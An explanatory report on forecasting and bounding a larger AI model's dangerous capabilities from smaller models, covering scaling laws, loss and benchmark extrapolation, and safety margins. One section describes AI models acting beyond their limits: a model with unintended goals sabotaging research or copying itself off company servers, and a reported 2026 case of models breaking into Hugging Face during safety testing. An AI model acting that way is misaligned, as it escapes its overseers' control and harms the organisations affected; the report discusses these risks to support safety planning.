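# Bounding a larger AI model's capabilities before and during pretraining

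## What would it mean to bound a model's capabilities before training it?

A capability bound is a claim that an AI model's ability will not exceed a stated level, with a stated degree of confidence. Such claims are useful to companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, because each new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. A few of these are dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without human direction. Several developers have published safety policies based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A developer can test a finished model against a threshold, but before training there is no model to test, so the developer has to infer any bound from smaller or earlier models.

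Developers and researchers disagree about how far that inference holds. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early proposal for testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, recommended that developers study smaller models before deciding to train a larger one, but warned that some abilities emerge only at greater scale. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called predicting the next model's abilities "a fun guessing game" (quoted in Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify*, 2024).

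### From small experiments to release

Work on a new model starts with cheap ones. The developer trains a range of small models, records how their error falls as they grow, and extends the curve to the size it has in mind. Developers use such curves, known as scaling laws, to compare design choices without paying for a full-size run each time, as *A Hitchhiker’s Guide to Scaling* (2024) explains. This stage yields a recipe: the architecture, data, optimiser settings and post-training that produce a model from a given amount of compute. (The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, as it learns.)

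Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) describes it as training a predictor on a very large body of data, and says the other methods in modern AI mostly harness the resulting intelligence. Engineers track progress through the pretraining loss, which is the model's average prediction error on text held out of training, so lower is better. They also save checkpoints, copies of the model partway through training, which evaluators can test much as they would a finished model.

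All training after pretraining counts as post-training. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. During post-training, a raw text predictor learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. Loss therefore doesn't measure all of the finished model's ability. After post-training, the developer connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The developer's staff begin to use the model, and public release usually comes last.

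Developers can test a model at every one of these points, but what the tests reveal depends on the timing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among the large developers, cautions that a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) may show little before fine-tuning, and that it is hard to predict a model's final abilities from early snapshots. Automated benchmarks take days, while closer tests of a specific dangerous skill can take a couple of weeks and usually happen near the end.

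The size of a training run can be measured by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. A single Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9×10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

Suppose a developer has trained model A with 3×10^25 operations, equivalent to running 10,000 such chips at full speed for 16 weeks. Model A completes 5% of a test made up of dangerous tasks, and the developer has set its threshold at 20%. The developer now plans to train model B with 3×10^26 operations. The scale-up, meaning the ratio of the next model's training compute to that of the last model tested, is ten, or one order of magnitude. Legal thresholds have been set in the same range. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a 2023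 US executive order required reports above 10^26. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months.

Raw operations understate the step from A to B if methods also improve. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. If B's recipe is twice as efficient as A's, B's effective compute is 6×10^26 operations, twenty times A's.

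### Why a test at release can come too late

A developer could skip the inference and instead train B, test it, and hold it back if it scores above 20%. This is reasonable for some risks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide deployment, so a developer can address it close to release.

Other dangers begin as soon as the weights exist. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes three in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A spy or criminal group can steal an unreleased model by copying its weights. An employee can secretly misuse it while the public does not know it exists. A model with goals its developer did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, perhaps even during training. METR also points out that a company can take a model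 off the market or end internal use, but ending the training run does not prevent theft, because the weights still exist.

This concern became less hypothetical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, acting on their own during safety testing, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents were also doing significant engineering work inside AI companies.

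Testing B's checkpoints would shorten the period of exposure but not remove it, because someone could steal or misuse any checkpoint's weights. Only a bound set before the run lets the developer put its security in place before those weights exist.

### A forecast is not a bound

A developer who asks what B will score on the dangerous tasks could get three kinds of answer. A point forecast gives a single number, such as 12%. A forecast with an error range might say that the score will probably be 12%, with a 90% chance of falling between 6% and 24%. An upper bound might say that the score will be below 20%, with 99% confidence. People often treat a point forecast as if it were an upper bound, though the two require quite different evidence.

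Suppose two forecasters both expect 12%, but the first gives a 90% range of 8% to 17% and the second gives 6% to 24%. If their errors follow a bell curve on the log-odds scale that statisticians use for percentages, B has just under a 1% chance of passing the threshold according to the first forecaster, and about an 11% chance according to the second. If the required confidence is 99%, only the first forecaster has a bound, even though their best guesses are identical. That bound also depends on the narrow range being justified, which takes evidence about how large the method's errors are.

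Average accuracy is weak evidence that a bound will hold. Researchers usually judge a forecasting method by a backtest, in which they use results from smaller or earlier models to predict those of models that have already been trained. Suppose a method misses by 2 percentage points in nineteen cases and by 20 points in one. Its average error is 2.9 points, which looks excellent. But if the large miss was an underestimate, a developer relying on the method would have had a one-in-twenty chance of training a model well past the capability threshold. Even with no large misses, twenty cases would be far too few to support a claim of 99% confidence.

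Safety decisions depend on the bad tail because underestimating B is worse than overestimating it. A developer that overestimates B spends money on safeguards it did not need or loses some months, but one that underestimates B has trained a dangerous model behind security meant for a harmless one. Developers already take this into account to some extent. In 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, although its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant thresholds and a best guess would have favored weaker safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company acted because it could not rule out that further testing would find such evidence.

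In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate high quantiles of benchmark scores for a given amount of pretraining compute, meaning scores that only a small share of models exceed. This is closer to what the developer of B needs than an average would be. But the estimates describe models that other people have already built, with the post-training methods of the time, and Zhang and colleagues treat whether the relationship is stable over time as an open question.

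### The argument against relying on the old result

The case against a bound set before training is short.

1. The developer tests A, with serious elicitation (the effort, by prompting, tools or fine-tuning, to make a model show the most it can do). A scores 5%, well under the threshold of 20%.
2. B will use ten times the training compute, and probably a somewhat different recipe.
3. Nobody knows precisely how the score on this test rises over a tenfold increase. B might reach 8%, or 40%.
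4. So the 5% is evidence about A. It does not show that B will stay under 20% unless the developer adds a premise about growth, and defends it.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spell out that premise most fully in *Declare and Justify*. They note that developers plan to test for precursor abilities, easier skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do appear first, and if the gap in compute between them and the dangerous abilities is wide enough, and the tests frequent enough, for someone to notice in time. Evaluators must also track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms as well as compute, and use this to forecast capabilities accurately. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a good track record could justify some trust in such forecasts, but none existed when they wrote, and they doubt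 there will be enough generations of models to build one before models become dangerous.

Recent history lends some support to step 3. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining might be hitting a wall. Less than two years later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reported that the loss of OpenAI's models had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This trend is in loss over time, so it does not refute any scaling law, which relates loss to compute. But anyone who had extrapolated the older trend would have made the dangerous error of badly underestimating how fast loss would fall.

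Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that no amount of more thorough testing can reliably forecast specific abilities within the current approach. The four steps show only that the old result is insufficient alone. They leave open whether other evidence could supply the missing premise, and a developer can collect data on how steeply ability rises with compute.

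### The argument for a margin

People who think a bound is feasible can accept all four steps and try to supply the premise. They argue that scaling is regular enough, and that a developer can scale up in small enough increments, for a safety margin to cover the growth in capability between one test and the next. The safety margin, here 15 percentage points, is the distance between the measured result and the threshold.

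Increasing compute in smaller steps, with a test after each, leaves more room for forecasting error. A score of 5% means odds of success of 1 to 19, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so B crosses the threshold if the scale-up multiplies A's odds by 4.75. Suppose that extrapolating from past models gives 12% for B, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. In a single tenfold jump, B passes 20% if the true trend (in log-odds) is only 1.6 times as steep as expected. If the developer instead doubles compute and tests again, the expected score is 6.5%, and the trend over that doubling would have to be more than five times as steep as expected for the model to pass 20% unobserved. Smaller steps require more testing, and either more training runs or a reliance on checkpoints.

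The Frontier Model Forum similarly reports from experience that developers who increase capabilities in small, planned increments typically face fewer unexpected jumps. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for smaller developers, requires a developer to write a "pre-scaleup safety case" before enlarging a leading model. In it, the developer uses test results, scaling laws and transcripts of the model's behaviour to justify how much further it can safely scale the model. A third party must approve the safety case, and the developer must stop scaling at the approved limit.

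A developer can also adjust a margin in response to evidence. Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for testing more often or lowering the alarm level if progress suggests that its "safety buffer" has become too thin. The reviewers were not satisfied with the company's explanation for the buffer, and gave it 25% for its account of how it factors post-training gains into the assessment.

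That criticism points to the margin's main weakness. The margin protects against a trend somewhat steeper than expected, but much less well against an ability that arrives all at once. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could happen. A precursor skill and the dangerous one may share an underlying cause and appear together, or a better way of eliciting abilities may raise both at once. In either case, a developer that tests after every doubling of compute still gets no warning. The case for the margin therefore depends on how smoothly the particular dangerous ability grows. The smoothest and best-studied curve in the field is for a different quantity, the pretraining loss.

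## How accurately can a larger model's loss be predicted from smaller models?

Developers forecast pretraining loss with scaling laws, which are formulas with a few adjustable constants. A developer trains a series of small models, each with several times the compute of the one before, and chooses the constants that make the formula best match their losses. It then uses the formula to predict the planned model's loss from its size and amount of training data.

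Extending a loss curve from smaller models to a larger one only makes sense if loss falls regularly with scale. In the experiments reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, so each tenfold increase multiplied the loss by roughly the same factor. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

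Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide compute between model size and training text. Given ten times more compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and trained it on 1.8 times more text, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the size and four times the data, and it did better on nearly every task. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule (the plan by which a model's adjustments shrink during training) in Kaplan and colleagues' small experiments. The schedule was the same for runs of every length, which made training on less text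 look worse than it was.

### The formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula that most later work has adopted or modified:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the predicted loss. Its unit is the nat per token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
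- E is a floor. Even a perfect predictor would have this much loss, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The constant A sets how large this term is, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training data, with B and β playing the same roles.

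(The constants A and B have nothing to do with models A and B in the running example.)

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, model A's 3×10^25 operations are enough for 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, and model B's 3×10^26 are enough for about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For model A, the size term is 406.4/(5×10^11)^0.34, or 0.043, and the data term is 410.7/(10^13)^0.28, or 0.094. Adding the floor, E, gives a loss of 1.827. The same calculation for model B gives 1.787.

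A fall of 0.04 in the loss reduces the part above the floor by 29%. The fall looks negligible because the floor, which no amount of training removes, makes up most of the loss at this scale. The geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the correct next tokens rises only from 16.1% to 16.7%.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later recovered 240 of the original data points from a published figure and refitted the same formula. Their constants were noticeably different: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the predicted fall in loss from model A to model B is a third smaller.

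| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Model A, size term + data term | 0.043 + 0.094 | 0.041 + 0.037 |
| Model A, loss | 1.827 | 1.895 |
| Model B, size term + data term | 0.029 + 0.068 | 0.028 + 0.024 |
| Model B, loss | 1.787 | 1.869 |
| Fall from A to B | 0.040 | 0.026 |

Both columns only illustrate the arithmetic, since model A would need at least 600 times the compute of any run in the original experiments. Still, the two fits use the same formula and largely the same data, and their predictions of model B's loss differ by 0.08, at least twice the drop from model A to model B that either fit predicts. A developer who has trained model A can measure its loss directly, which removes much of the uncertainty about the level of loss but not the uncertainty about how steeply loss falls.

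The original error ranges were further off than the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that governs how model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about 50 times wider, and calculated that a range as narrow as the original would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of the original team's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. For anyone setting a bound, an error range that is far too narrow is a worse mistake than slightly wrong constants. The practical advice to grow model and data together held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed it after perturbing the original analysis in various ways.

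The choice of formula can matter more than the constants. Many researchers have fitted a power law of loss against compute with no floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys these fits and reports exponents of about 0.05 in nearly every one. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts loss by 11%. Starting from 1.83, model B would reach 1.63, which is below the floor in both columns of the table. A law without a floor can't hold forever, because its predicted loss falls toward zero, which would mean predicting text perfectly. But it may not be possible to tell from the small models alone where the law stops holding.

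### Tests against larger models

A backtest can show how much these uncertainties matter. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) fitted a version of the formula to five small runs, the largest with 411 million parameters. They used it to predict the loss of two models that took about 300 times more compute than the small runs: one with 1.4 billion parameters and an unusually large amount of training data for its size, and one with 6.9 billion parameters and the usual amount. Both predictions were within 0.7% of the actual loss.

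For model B, an error of 0.7% would be 0.0125 nats, or about a third of the predicted fall in loss from model A. The dangerous case is a loss lower than forecast. With an error of this size in that direction, B would be as good as a model that the developer expected to need two and a half times the compute. The test was also somewhat easier than a blind forecast, because Gadre and colleagues chose their small models after a search over 435 candidates and set aside a group whose loss fell below the trend.

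OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to models trained by the same methods with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The report describes the prediction as highly accurate but gives no figure for the error. The result shows what a developer achieved in a single run after putting much of the project's effort into training methods that behave predictably as models grow.

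Results from 2026 are more mixed. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that Hoffmann's formula extrapolated well to about 20 times the compute of the largest fitted run, but deteriorated quickly at 100 times and beyond. They saw the same pattern in the data on which Hoffmann and colleagues developed the formula. Their own alternative, which remained accurate at 1,000 times the compute, imitates training with a simplified mathematical system and accounts for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments. Its error was more than three times that of Hoffmann's formula on the small models used for fitting, but less than a third as large on the large held-out models. A close fit to the small runs is therefore poor evidence that a curve will extrapolate. *Skaling* (2026) also reports errors that grow with distance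 from the fitted range. In one collection of runs, Hoffmann's formula was about three times further off for the most distant models than for those inside the range.

*Meta Models* (2026) compares several prediction methods on Delphi, a set of 88 training runs that share one recipe. It fits them to runs of up to 3×10^20 operations and predicts the loss of seven larger runs, the largest of which used 333 times that compute. A standard fit of Hoffmann's formula missed by 0.149 nats on average, the Delphi team's own earlier forecast by 0.018, and a machine-learning method that corrects the formula's errors by 0.009. Even this last method missed by 0.032 on the largest run, at least five times its error on any of the others. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same family of models but measures loss on worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Its curve also became inaccurate once the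 fit left out enough of the larger models.

Loss predictions from small models can be very accurate outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to small models trained on particle-physics data and used it to predict the losses of five larger models, with a maximum error of 0.66% at up to 113 times the compute. The paper tried a range of learning rates at every model size and kept the best run.

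Model B needs a far shorter extrapolation than most of these. If the developer trained model A and a series of smaller models with the recipe it will use for B, the scale-up is only tenfold, which is within the range where Hoffmann's formula has done well. It seems reasonable to expect an error of about 1% or less. Turning that into a bound with 99% confidence is harder, because only a handful of tests on large runs have been published.

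### When small experiments mislead

Accurate prediction requires well-tuned small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see an imprecise one, and with 256 an accurate one. Smaller models were harder to tune. Among randomly chosen settings, 7.9% came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

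Poor tuning can bias a forecast in either direction. If the developer tunes the smallest models badly, their losses are too high, the fitted curve is too steep, and the predicted loss for the large model is too low. For safety purposes this error is harmless, because it overestimates the large model. But tuning is most expensive for the largest models in the series, and a developer who tunes them less to save money will fit a curve that is too shallow and underestimate the next model.

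Forecasts are subject to statistical noise even when the models are well tuned. Lourie and colleagues successfully extrapolated their curves to a model of 268 million parameters, eight times larger than any in the fit. But when they repeated the fit on independent samples of runs and extended the curves much further, the estimated loss floors varied wildly. The floor has little effect on small models' loss, so small models provide little information about it, yet it eventually dominates the forecast. This affected their comparison of two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals in a stable range. The design that did worse in the experiments appeared to overtake the other at sizes beyond any they tested if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one.

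Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far apart equally good curves can be. For four published sets of experiments, they took the standard fit and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest run. The highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread came from standard fitting programs missing the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed 75-fold. The paper provides an algorithm that calculates the highest and lowest loss predicted by any near-best curve. A developer who wants an upper bound on ability should use the lowest, since lower loss means a better model. This bound allows for error in the constants but still assumes that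 the formula is correct.

The data must also stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits Hoffmann's formula to 117 models trained on computer code and gets a floor of 0.22, compared with 1.69 in the original fit to general text. A rival formula fits the same runs slightly better (an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%) and implies a floor of zero. Accuracy also depends on the text used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues trained models on English web pages and found large prediction errors in many cases when they measured loss on code, but not when they measured it on German text.

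Finally, the forecast holds only if the larger run doesn't hit a limit that the smaller runs didn't. Hoffmann and colleagues trained every model in their analysis on less than one pass through the data. Model B would need 32 trillion tokens, and a developer with fewer must repeat some, which the formula does not cover. Gadre and colleagues found that the trend also broke down with only five tokens per parameter. Such bottlenecks usually make the large model worse than forecast, which wastes money but doesn't push it past a capability bound. A gradual bend in the curve is harder to classify. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed one in their results, where extrapolating from the smallest third of the models gave a different forecast than extrapolating from the largest third.

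### Why a changed recipe needs a new curve

A scaling law describes how loss changes as a developer adds compute to a particular training recipe. Chinchilla used a different recipe from Gopher and no more compute, yet its loss was lower on every part of a large collection of test texts. A curve fitted to Gopher and the smaller models in its family would therefore have overestimated Chinchilla's loss, however precise the fit.

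In the simplest case, a new recipe changes only the effective compute. If B's recipe is twice as efficient as A's, the developer can read the old curve at twice B's actual compute. With the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, this lowers B's predicted loss from 1.787 to 1.778. But a new architecture or dataset may also change the floor or the exponents. Its advantage will then grow or shrink with scale, and a multiplier measured on small models will be wrong for large ones. In that case, the developer has to train a new series of small models with the new recipe and fit the curve again. Loss histories that span several generations of a company's models, such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic, can't replace this new fit because they mix changes of recipe with increases in compute.

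Refitting uses small runs that take little compute compared with the final one, but it has to happen after the recipe is fixed. If a developer improves its data or optimiser partway through planning, its existing forecast is for a model it no longer intends to train. Even a correct forecast of B's loss predicts only its average error over a large amount of text. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that this average can fall smoothly while scores on individual tasks improve, level off or get worse.

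## How accurately can a larger model's test scores be predicted?

Model A's score of 5% and the threshold of 20% are shares of tasks completed, so a loss forecast only helps if the developer can convert loss into a score. Researchers have tried to do this, and have also tried to skip the conversion by fitting scores directly to training compute. Both approaches usually assume an S-shaped curve, because a score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%. The score climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few questions are left to get right. A developer whose models are all on the lower part of the curve has to use a few low scores to estimate where the steep part begins.

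### Predicting the loss first

The two-step method predicts test scores from task loss, which measures a model's error on the correct answers to the test's questions rather than its average error over general text. The developer trains a series of small models and fits a curve that predicts task loss from compute, or from model size and data. The developer then fits a second, S-shaped curve that converts task loss into a score. To forecast a larger model's score, the developer predicts its task loss with the first curve and enters that value into the second.

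Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to predict the test scores of two models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. Their "ladder" of small models ranged from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and took about 1% of the compute used for the two large models. On four of eight multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores for both models. On the other four, they were off by an average of 6.9 points. If the developer predicted a score of 12% for model B and that prediction was too low by the same amount, the true score would be about 19%, just short of the threshold.

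Meta tried a much longer extrapolation before training its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the small runs used between 6×10^18 and 10^22 operations, and the final model used 3.8×10^25, or 3,800 times as many as the largest small run. Meta first fitted a straight line from compute to task loss using only the small runs. It then fitted a curve from task loss to score, adding its older Llama 2 models to the data. Those models had used far more compute than the small runs, so the curve required much less extrapolation than the line. This approach assumes that a given task loss corresponds to the same score in both generations, although Llama 2 had different training data and split text into tokens differently.

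Meta published the result for one test, ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. Meta calls the forecast quite accurate and says it only slightly underestimated the final score, but gives no figure. One test on one model can't show how often larger underestimates occur.

The accuracy of a prediction can depend heavily on which measure is extrapolated. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates ARC Challenge scores from early checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. Curves based on ordinary loss missed by 7 or 13 points, depending on their shape, while a curve based on how often the correct token was among the model's top three guesses missed by 2 points.

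### Fitting the score directly to compute

Every two-step forecast carries the error of the first curve into the second, and on the steep part of the S a small error in loss becomes a large error in score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoided this by dropping the loss altogether. Their formula is

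−log Q = A/C^α

- Q is the share of questions the model gets right. On a multiple-choice test, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the score so that guessing counts as zero.
- C is the training compute.
- A and α are constants, different for each test, that the developer fits to its smaller models.

They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics and programming. After fitting the formula to runs of at most 6×10^21 operations, they predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 points, with a range from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics word problems).

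Krajewski and colleagues also ran two versions of the two-step method on their own models. The two versions were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. In one case, a two-step curve fitted the smaller runs better than a direct curve but extrapolated less accurately. Li and Maddison found the same pattern for loss.

In the formula, model A's score of 5% corresponds to −log Q = 3.0, and the threshold of 20% corresponds to 1.61. Ten times the compute divides 3.0 by 10^α, so model B crosses the threshold if α is greater than 0.27. The developer can't learn α from model A alone and needs scores from smaller models, which would probably be lower than 5%.

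Krajewski and colleagues excluded every run that scored less than 5 points above chance, because such low scores varied too much and disturbed the fit. Under that rule, model A would only just qualify, and the developer might have no other runs to fit. They add that extrapolation is reliable only above some amount of compute, which differs from test to test. They also report average errors but not the calibrated ranges a developer would need for a bound. The curves also depend on the mix of training data. When the team trained on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed around chance.

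### The GPT-4 coding forecast

OpenAI had used nearly the same formula two years earlier to extrapolate across a much larger gap in compute. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI registered predictions of how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks in Python. It based the predictions on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and used only information available before the training run.

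The company predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, rather than the ordinary score. On this measure, an improvement from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%. Problems with pass rates of 1% and 81% have an ordinary average of 41%, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to 9%. A developer can therefore see progress on hard problems long before the ordinary score rises, provided it samples enough attempts to catch rare successes.

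OpenAI divided the problems into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models had done on them, and made a forecast for each group. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 scored below the forecast on the easiest group.

The forecast left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI had restricted the method to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It suspected that the same law held for the excluded problems but did not show it. They made up only about 9% of the test, a small omission for general planning, but they are the important part for a capability bound because the developer wants to know about tasks that its small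 models never complete. OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, performance had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### A limit of about two orders of magnitude

A single successful forecast does not show how far beyond small models a method can predict. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* by forecasting from only the smallest models, then adding larger ones until the forecast became reliable. They used Pythia, a family of eight public models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, because its creators had saved checkpoints throughout training and recorded how much text each checkpoint had been trained on.

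The team gave each model many attempts at 128 problems from GSM8K and another 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Their measure was pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They fitted it with

−log(pass-at-k) = E + C₀/C^α

This is Krajewski and colleagues' formula with a floor, E, added. A floor on the left-hand side means a ceiling on the pass rate.

Schaeffer and colleagues backtested the formula by predicting the GSM8K result of the 12-billion-parameter model after 300 billion tokens of training, or 2.16×10^22 operations. They fitted the formula to every checkpoint below a compute cap, predicted the target's result, then raised the cap and repeated the test. With one attempt or 100 attempts per problem, the forecast was reliable only when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts,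 it had to be within about 1.5 orders, or roughly a thirtieth of the target's compute. When the fit contained only smaller models, the errors grew and the formula's constants became unstable.

Even within the reliable range, the prediction error levelled off at about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, whether the model had one attempt or 100. For a model with a true pass rate of 12%, the forecast could therefore fall anywhere from 9.7% to 14.8%, which would be accurate enough for many safety decisions.

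Two variations did not extend the range much. Separating compute into model size and training data gave a closer fit, and the forecasts became reliable at 2 to 2.5 orders of magnitude. The other variation predicted the pass rate from the probability that a model gives to a reference solution written in advance. The constants in that formula barely changed when the fit included only models five orders of magnitude below the target, but its forecasts were about as accurate as the others overall. The formula also needs the target model's own probability for the reference solutions, which a developer cannot measure before training.

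Model B is one order of magnitude above model A, well within the limit. But the limit comes from one family of models and one target model, which used about 1/1,400 of model A's compute. On MATH, some of the fitted constants stabilized three orders of magnitude below the target and others only one order below, and Schaeffer and colleagues do not know why.

Their fitted constants also show how much the answer depends on the test. Suppose model A scores 5% and its compute rises tenfold.

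| Constants taken from | Floor (E) | Exponent (α) | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one attempt | 2 | 0.12 | 6% |
| GSM8K, 10,000 attempts | 0 | 0.38 | 28% |
| MATH, 10,000 attempts | 0.45 | 0.58 | 33% |

These figures are illustrative because nobody knows the constants for a test of dangerous tasks. Still, with the same starting score and scale-up, B ends up far below the threshold in the first row and well above it in the other two, and the number of attempts alone accounts for most of that difference.

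The floor of 2 in the first row implies that no amount of compute would raise the single-attempt pass rate on GSM8K above 14%. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 92% on the same benchmark, with five worked examples in the prompt and some of the benchmark's training problems in its training data. The 14% ceiling may describe what Pythia's recipe could achieve, but it would have been far too low as an upper bound on language models in general.

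### Using other developers' models

A developer that lacks a suitable series of small models can use results from public ones. But different model families get very different results from the same compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaced compute with a measure of general ability.

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Using principal component analysis, which identifies combinations of scores that rise and fall together, they found that three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, this average rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict a model's score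 on a harder test from the three combinations.

For most tests, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with at most 8.4×10^22 operations and used it to predict the scores of 30 larger ones. They also registered their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newly released models. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 450 times the cutoff compute. Other researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability on four of the tests. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors for the main held-out models on a 100-point scale.

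| Test | Forecast from compute | Forecast from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |
| AgentBench | – | 1.5 |
| AgentBoard | – | 6 |

The last two tests, AgentBench and AgentBoard, are the closest in this research to the tasks that worry safety teams, because the model has to act over many rounds. Compute figures were not available for some of the models in these tests. The results look impressive, but they cover only two held-out models for AgentBench (GPT-4 and Claude 2) and one for AgentBoard (GPT-4).

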